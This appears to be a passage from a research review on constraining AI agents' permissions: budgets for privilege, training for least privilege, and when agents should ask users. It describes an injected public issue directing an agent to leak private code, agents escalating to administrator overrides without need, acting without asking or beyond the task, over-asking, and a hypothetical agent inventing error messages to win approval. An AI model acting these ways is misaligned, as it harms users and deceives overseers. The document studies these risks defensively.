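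These results favour starting with a small budget and revising it during the task. When Ouyang and colleagues replayed recorded runs, a budget that followed the updated forecast used 21.3% fewer tokens than a fixed one and completed as many runs. Because these were recordings, the test couldn't show whether an agent would behave differently under such a budget.

### Elastic least privilege

An overseer can put a price on permissions too. Parkinson and colleagues propose a system called elastic least privilege, which has five main parts:

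- **Baseline.** The permissions an agent always holds, at no charge.
- **Envelope.** The most it can ever hold unless its owner changes the policy.
- **Ceiling.** Combinations that it may never hold, whatever it can pay.
- **Leases.** Every permission above the baseline is a lease. In their example, it lasts at most 60 minutes for reading and 20 for writing.
- **Budget.** The agent pays for each minute it holds extra permissions, from a budget that refills over time. If the budget runs out, it loses all of them.

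The system charges an agent for the extra permissions it holds. It adds up their weights, which are 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administration, and multiplies the total by 1 / (1 − φ), where φ is the share of a forbidden combination already present in the session. The charge therefore grows as the agent approaches that combination. Under Meta's Rule of Two, the multiplier is 1.5 for an agent with one of the three dangerous properties and 3 for an agent with two, and the system refuses the third. Repeated requests carry a surcharge that fades with time.

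In the earlier example of a failing build, the assistant has already read public issues, which count as untrusted input, so reading the code costs 1 × 1.5 = 1.5 units a minute. Write access would add a second dangerous property, the ability to publish, so holding both permissions would cost (1 + 3) × 3 = 12 units a minute. The careful assistant reads for six minutes, then adds write access for six more at 14 units a minute because of the surcharge, and pays 93 units in total. Requesting both permissions at the start for 20 minutes would cost 240 units.

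The same settings also limit an attack in which an instruction hidden in a public issue tells the assistant to collect its user's private code and publish it. The assistant requests one private repository a minute. By the eighth, the cost has risen from 3.5 units a minute to 49.3, and the assistant can't afford a ninth. The owner then receives a single notice, which grows to cover requests for 22 private repositories, although the assistant was only supposed to summarize issues. About ten minutes later the budget runs out, and the assistant loses access to all eight repositories.

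The ceiling, not the budget, prevented the leak in this example. It blocked an agent that had read both untrusted text and private code from publishing anything. A budget that limits how long an agent holds access can't by itself keep a file secret, because the agent can disclose the file in seconds. Parkinson and colleagues recommend putting permissions whose misuse can't be undone under the ceiling or requiring approval for each use.

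The idea of pricing access is older than AI agents. In 2004 JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government, proposed that intelligence staff pay for access to documents with tokens priced by risk. Later designs let employees trade such tokens or charged them more for powerful roles. Elastic least privilege adapts these designs to agents, but nobody has yet tested it. The figures in the example come from a short simulation whose settings Parkinson and colleagues chose to illustrate the model.

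### Why would an agent care about its budget?

The older schemes relied on self-interest, since employees who used up their tokens could expect an audit or a difficult conversation with a manager. Parkinson and colleagues acknowledge that an agent has no such fear and no inherent reason to save its budget. But they argue that an agent can't finish its task if it runs out, so an agent whose goal is to finish has a reason to use less.

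Their own example shows how weak this reason can be. The assistant starts with 600 units, enough for either the 93-unit plan or the 240-unit plan. If its only goal is to fix the build, it has no reason to choose the 93-unit plan.

With the other settings unchanged, a smaller budget wouldn't help, because any budget small enough to block the broad request would also block the careful plan. The system grants a request only if the budget could support the new rate for ten minutes, which takes 120 units for the broad request. The careful assistant needs 140 units by its second request because of the surcharge. Exempting requests that follow naturally from the task would remove this penalty for asking in stages, but somebody would have to decide which requests qualify.

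Experiments show that agents respond to budgets, though not always by using less. In *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) showed web-research agents a running count of the tool calls they had left. With the count and a limit of 10 calls per tool, Gemini 2.5 Pro answered about as many questions correctly as it did with no count and a limit of 100, at 31.3% lower cost. But when both versions had a limit of 10, the one with the count cost more per question (6.8 cents against 5.2) and answered more questions correctly (12.8% against 10.3%). The count came with advice to make the best use of the available resources, and the agent seems to have tried to use its budget well rather than save it.

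The version with a limit of 100 searches and no count made only about 14 per question. Agents don't always use everything they are allowed, so a generous limit can do little harm on tasks where they stop early on their own.

Models also differ in how closely they follow instructions about resources. When Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked agents to work for a given time, GPT-6 Astra finished within 5% of the requested time in 63% of runs, while Claude Fable 5.1 did so in only 4%. A price that makes one model ask for less may therefore not work on another.

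A hard limit, by contrast, works regardless of the agent's goals, provided that the agent can't get around it. Parkinson and colleagues make sub-agents share their parent's budget, so an agent can't multiply its allowance by delegating. But attackers can block legitimate work by tricking an agent into using up its budget.

Prices may affect the people who run agents more than the agents themselves. If a company charges each team for the memory and permissions its agents hold, the team has a reason to choose a model that requests less, narrow the default permissions and fix a tool that keeps requesting too much, even if the prices don't change how the agents behave.

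Parkinson and colleagues suggest comparing four versions of the same agent to find out whether prices can also influence agents directly. One would receive no information about privilege, one an instruction to prefer less of it, one a list of prices, and one the prices together with an enforced budget. If the list of prices alone reduced excess access, developers could add it to existing tools with little effort. If only the enforced budget did, the benefit would come from the limit. The test should include tasks for which the budget covers both a careful plan and a wasteful one, because the agent must be able to choose either plan for its choice to show whether it responds to prices.

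## Can agents be trained to ask only for what they need?

Limits and prices change what an agent can get, but developers can also train the agent itself to prefer narrow access. In the most direct attempt so far, Yang and colleagues more than halved one small model's over-privileged choices. But ordinary tools were enough for every training task, so the model had no chance to learn when to ask for more.

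### What developers say they want

*Claude's Constitution* describes the values and behaviour that Anthropic wants from its general-purpose models. Anthropic uses the document in training and treats it as the final authority on Claude's character, but acknowledges that Claude may not always live up to it.

OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, whose October 2025 edition lists controlling side effects and staying within bounds among the ways to limit the damage from a model's errors (OpenAI, 2025). OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* adds that when instructions leave gaps, an agent should fill in the details itself while carefully controlling its effects on the real world.

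OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values in October 2026. According to *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, models should use good judgement when their instructions don't cover a situation, while remaining faithful to human intent and oversight. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) found the new version similar to the old in philosophy and practice. Mowshowitz's main complaint was that many of the new examples have obvious answers and don't help with difficult cases.

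Judging what an agent needs is often difficult. If the user has put a repository off limits, the agent can stay within bounds by leaving it alone. But if the user has allowed both a broad tool and a narrow one, the agent stays within bounds whichever it picks, even if the narrow one would be enough.

### Training against harmful requests

Developers already train models to refuse harmful requests, and this training might also make them more careful about access. Yang and colleagues tested this with AgentAlign, an existing method that trains agents on examples of harmful and harmless multi-step tasks. Before and after the training, they measured two models' harm scores and refusal rates on AgentHarm, a benchmark of malicious requests, and their rate of over-privileged choices on ToolPrivBench.

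| Model | Harm score | Refusals | Over-privileged choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-8B | 67.4% | 0% | 68.8% |
| Ministral-8B with AgentAlign | 10.5% | 79.5% | 62.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 41.9% | 21.6% | 50.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B with AgentAlign | 6.7% | 85.8% | 60.7% |

Both models became much safer by the usual measure, but one made slightly fewer over-privileged choices and the other made more. A likely reason is that AgentAlign teaches a model to recognise requests it should refuse, whereas the requests in ToolPrivBench are ordinary and the agent goes wrong by using more privilege than it needs to carry them out. The results show that a good score for refusing harmful requests is no evidence that an agent will limit its access to what it needs, though two models are too few to show that such training usually makes over-privilege worse.

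### Prompts, examples and rewards

The easiest remedy is to instruct agents to limit their requests. Yang and colleagues told agents to prefer the least powerful tools, avoid higher permissions unless necessary, and retry at the same permission level before escalating. Agents then made fewer over-privileged choices, but the instruction helped less after ordinary tools had failed. This is a serious weakness because such failures trigger most of the over-privileged choices in stronger models such as GPT-5.2.

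They then trained three small Qwen models in two stages. In the first, each model learned from 1,994 worked examples in which an agent compares the tools' permissions, recognises that an error is temporary, and continues with an ordinary tool. A much larger model, Qwen3.5-397B, wrote the examples, although it had itself used a powerful tool too early in about a third of scenarios in the main test.

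The second stage used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and training makes its higher-scoring attempts more likely. Each model attempted tasks eight times, and every attempt earned a basic reward:

| What the agent did | Reward |
|---|---|
| Finished the task with ordinary tools alone | 1 |
| Tried all three ordinary tools before any powerful one, but didn't finish with them | 0.3 |
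| Stopped without finishing and without using a powerful tool | 0.1 |
| Used a powerful tool before trying all three ordinary ones | −1 |

A smaller adjustment discouraged long or inefficient attempts. Under the basic rewards, an agent scores higher by giving up than by taking a shortcut, no matter how unlikely the ordinary tools are to work.

Both stages seem to matter. Without the worked examples, one model's rewards fell to nearly zero, probably because it rarely produced a successful attempt to learn from.

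After both stages, Qwen3-8B's rate of over-privileged choices fell from 64.9% to 27.0%. The final rates were 39.7% for Qwen3-4B and 18.9% for Qwen3-4B-Thinking, a version that reasons at length before it acts. All three improved more than with the instruction alone and kept most of their other abilities. The largest loss was on MetaTool, a test of choosing suitable tools, where Qwen3-4B's score dropped from 79.4 to 76.1.

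One pair of runs shows the change in behaviour. A user asked Qwen3-4B to correct an article's publication time, but the normal editing tool returned an error saying it was down for maintenance. The untrained model switched to an administrator's override. The trained model submitted a correction through the editors' usual process, got another temporary error, retried and succeeded. Its reasoning showed that it hesitated to use the override partly because the user might not have administrator rights. That doubt was about authorisation, though the override also turned out to be unnecessary for the task.

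Even the best of the three still made over-privileged choices about twice as often as GPT-5.2, which did not have this training. Nobody has shown how much the method would help a model that already makes relatively few such choices.

The training design also limits what the models could learn. Training used the same pattern of temporary errors as ToolPrivBench, so a model could do well on the test tasks, even though they were new, by learning to call the same tool again. The ordinary tools were always sufficient, so a model that never used a powerful tool would have earned full marks. Such a model would be stuck if the calendar tool really couldn't open the user's calendar.

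The agents also already had all six tools, so they never had to ask anyone for access. To teach an agent when to make a request, training would need pairs of similar-looking tasks, one that the agent can finish with ordinary tools and one that it can't. The agent would be penalised for requesting more access in the first and for giving up in the second.

### Asking too often

An agent that has learned only to avoid excess access may refuse access that its task requires, as agents did in the phone experiment. If it has learned only to get approval before acting, it can ask about everything, and its user will soon stop reading the questions.

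Whether a question is worth asking depends on what it costs and what it might prevent. Let p be the chance that the user would object to an action, h the harm if the agent goes ahead anyway, and c the cost of interrupting the user. If the user always answers correctly, the agent should ask when:

p × h > c

Suppose an interruption takes two minutes. If a wrongly deleted folder would take four hours to rebuild, the agent should ask whenever the chance of an objection is above 0.8%. For a wrongly renamed file that would take three minutes to fix, that threshold rises to 67%.

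Careless answers raise these thresholds. Anthropic's testers refused 13.6% of dangerous commands. If a question prevents only that share of the harm, the threshold for deleting the folder rises to about 6%. By encouraging careless answers, each needless question can make the useful ones less effective.

Users complain more often about agents that ask too little than about agents that ask too much. Mittal and colleagues used a language model to search 163,487 Reddit posts for accounts of agents mishandling delegated work, and it found 6,623. The agent took a consequential step without asking in 4.2% of these accounts, and asked when it should have gone ahead in 1.2%. In a further 7.5%, the agent did work outside the task, and in 9.1% it used more time, money or computing power than the user thought the task warranted.

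These shares don't show how common each fault is, since people choose what to post about. They were almost unrelated to the faults that the experienced users in the same study reported having experienced. Those users rated needless asking among the least serious faults, at 1.9 out of 5, compared with 4.2 for bypassing a security control. But they were rating single incidents, and the main harm from needless questions builds up over many incidents.

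### Models make both mistakes

*DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) measured both faults in ten models. Each of its 156 short scenarios gives a user's instruction, some context and one proposed action. The model can act, ask for permission, ask for a missing fact, or refuse. Three computer science students labelled the scenarios, and the majority label was used as the correct answer.

Every model erred in both directions. GPT-5.6 Sol chose to act in 54.8% of the cases where the students would have held back, and held back in 19.4% of the cases where they would have acted. For Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, the figures were 20.2% and 29.0%. The students were unanimous on only 79 scenarios, so some of what counts as an error here is a matter of opinion, and a developer who used such labels for training would be teaching the model a disputed standard.

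The models were stricter than the students about actions that nobody had requested. In one scenario, the user asks the agent to review tomorrow's calendar for conflicts and report back, and the proposed action is to move a meeting. Across 12 pairs of scenarios like this, models chose to act 78 to 100 percentage points less often when the user hadn't requested the action. The share of students' votes for acting fell only from 80.6% to 52.8%.

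That strictness may not last when a model can use tools. Pochampally also gave the models 48 of the scenarios as tasks to carry out, with an option to ask the user. Every model asked less often than it had when judging a proposed action. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite asked in 4.2% of cases, down from 47.5%. The two tests differed in several ways, including whether the model saw the proposed action, so the cause is unclear.

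How a question is presented also affects whether a model chooses to act. When the same choices were presented in five equivalent ways, the share of cases in which GPT-OSS-20B chose to act varied by as much as 52.5 percentage points, compared with at most 4.2 points for Claude Opus 4.8. So developers can't assume that restraint a model learns from one style of prompt will appear with another.

Models do much better with explicit rules. When a written policy settled whether to act or ask, the three models Pochampally tested chose correctly at least 97% of the time, and their few mistakes were all unnecessary questions. The prompt in ToolPrivBench had a weak effect, but it allowed higher permissions when "necessary" and left the agent to judge when that was. A rule such as "use the administrator's tool only after two failed retries of each ordinary tool" would leave the agent less to judge,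 but it could lead to bad decisions in situations its writer hadn't foreseen.

### Does restraint carry over to new situations?

A developer can't train an agent on every tool and every kind of failure, so the value of this training depends on how far it generalises. Evidence from alignment training more broadly is mixed. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic trained older Claude models to advise people on ethical dilemmas. The models' own misbehaviour fell to about zero on a quite different test, which put them in fictional dilemmas. Training directly on cases like those in the test improved scores on that test but not the results of separate audits.

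Yang and colleagues' method resembles the less successful kind, since its training tasks closely match its test. It could still generalise, because its worked examples include reasons as well as choices. A developer could check this by testing the trained models on the phone permissions experiment or AuthorizationBench, which involve other kinds of excess. Another useful test would be to train a model to advise people on which permissions to grant, then check whether the model's own choices improve.

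More recent experience is less encouraging. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic (2026) wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

A model can also pass a test of restraint without learning to judge risk. To demonstrate this, Pochampally wrote a rule that chose a response by looking for certain risky words and phrases. The rule agreed with the students on 69.1% of scenarios, more often than eight of the ten models did. But in 48 pairs of scenarios that differed in one respect that ought to matter, such as whether the user could undo the action, the rule changed its answer in only 9. Training that rewarded agreement alone could produce a model with the same flaw, one that asks before deleting a worthless temporary file but overwrites a thesis without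 asking.

### Does rewarding good justifications teach need or persuasion?

Rewarding an agent for justifying its requests well could teach it to write whatever wins approval. Suppose a reviewer approves 10% of an agent's unneeded requests when the agent describes them plainly, and 40% when it invents an error message. If each approval earns one point, inventing the message earns 0.3 points more per request on average, so training will favour it.

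The developer can reverse this by using tasks whose minimal permissions are known and subtracting one point for each unneeded request that the reviewer approves. The agent then loses an average of 0.1 points when it describes a request plainly and 0.4 when it invents an error. The reward must depend on whether the task needed the access, because a persuasive agent can influence the reviewer's decision.

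Yang and colleagues avoided the problem by scoring only which tools the agent called. But their worked examples taught the models to write out an analysis of privileges. An overseer shouldn't treat such an analysis as evidence, because a trained model may write fluently about least privilege whether or not it has checked the alternatives.

Training an agent to make fewer unneeded requests could lose much of its benefit if it also makes the agent more persuasive. Suppose an agent makes 50 unneeded requests a month and its reviewer refuses 60% of them, so 20 are approved. If training cut unneeded requests by 58%, as it cut over-privileged choices in Qwen3-8B, the agent would make 21, and about eight would be approved. But if the same training made the agent's justifications so convincing that the reviewer refused only 10%, about 19 would be approved.

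### Trained restraint and enforced limits

The best argument for training is that reviewers never see most of what agents do. If 1% of the 9,280 unreviewed actions in OpenAI's Codex example used access the task didn't need, improving the reviewer would catch none of those roughly 93 actions. A more restrained model would take fewer such actions and send its user fewer needless requests.

Enforcement doesn't depend on what the model learned. A read-only token blocks an upload even when an attacker is directing the agent, a case that Yang and colleagues' training didn't cover. The token also works the same way after the developer replaces the model, whereas somebody has to measure restraint again in each new version.

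Developers can combine training with other controls. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes agents that work continuously on a user's behalf. OpenAI trains the underlying model to understand what the user means. It also gives each agent a separate workspace, lets users set rules about what the agent may do, and runs a separate check before the agent acts.

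Users often rely on instructions instead. When Mittal and colleagues asked people how they would prevent a fault from recurring, the most common answer (36%) was to change the agent's instructions. People who had only imagined a fault were more inclined to restrict the agent's permissions than people who had experienced one. Instructions are quicker to change than permissions, but they work only if the agent follows them.

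An agent that has never misused a broad token may still be unsafe with looser limits, because its record may contain no attacks and few of the tool failures that lead agents to seek more access. Its owner also gains little by loosening the limits, because an agent that seldom seeks more access will seldom run into a narrow limit.
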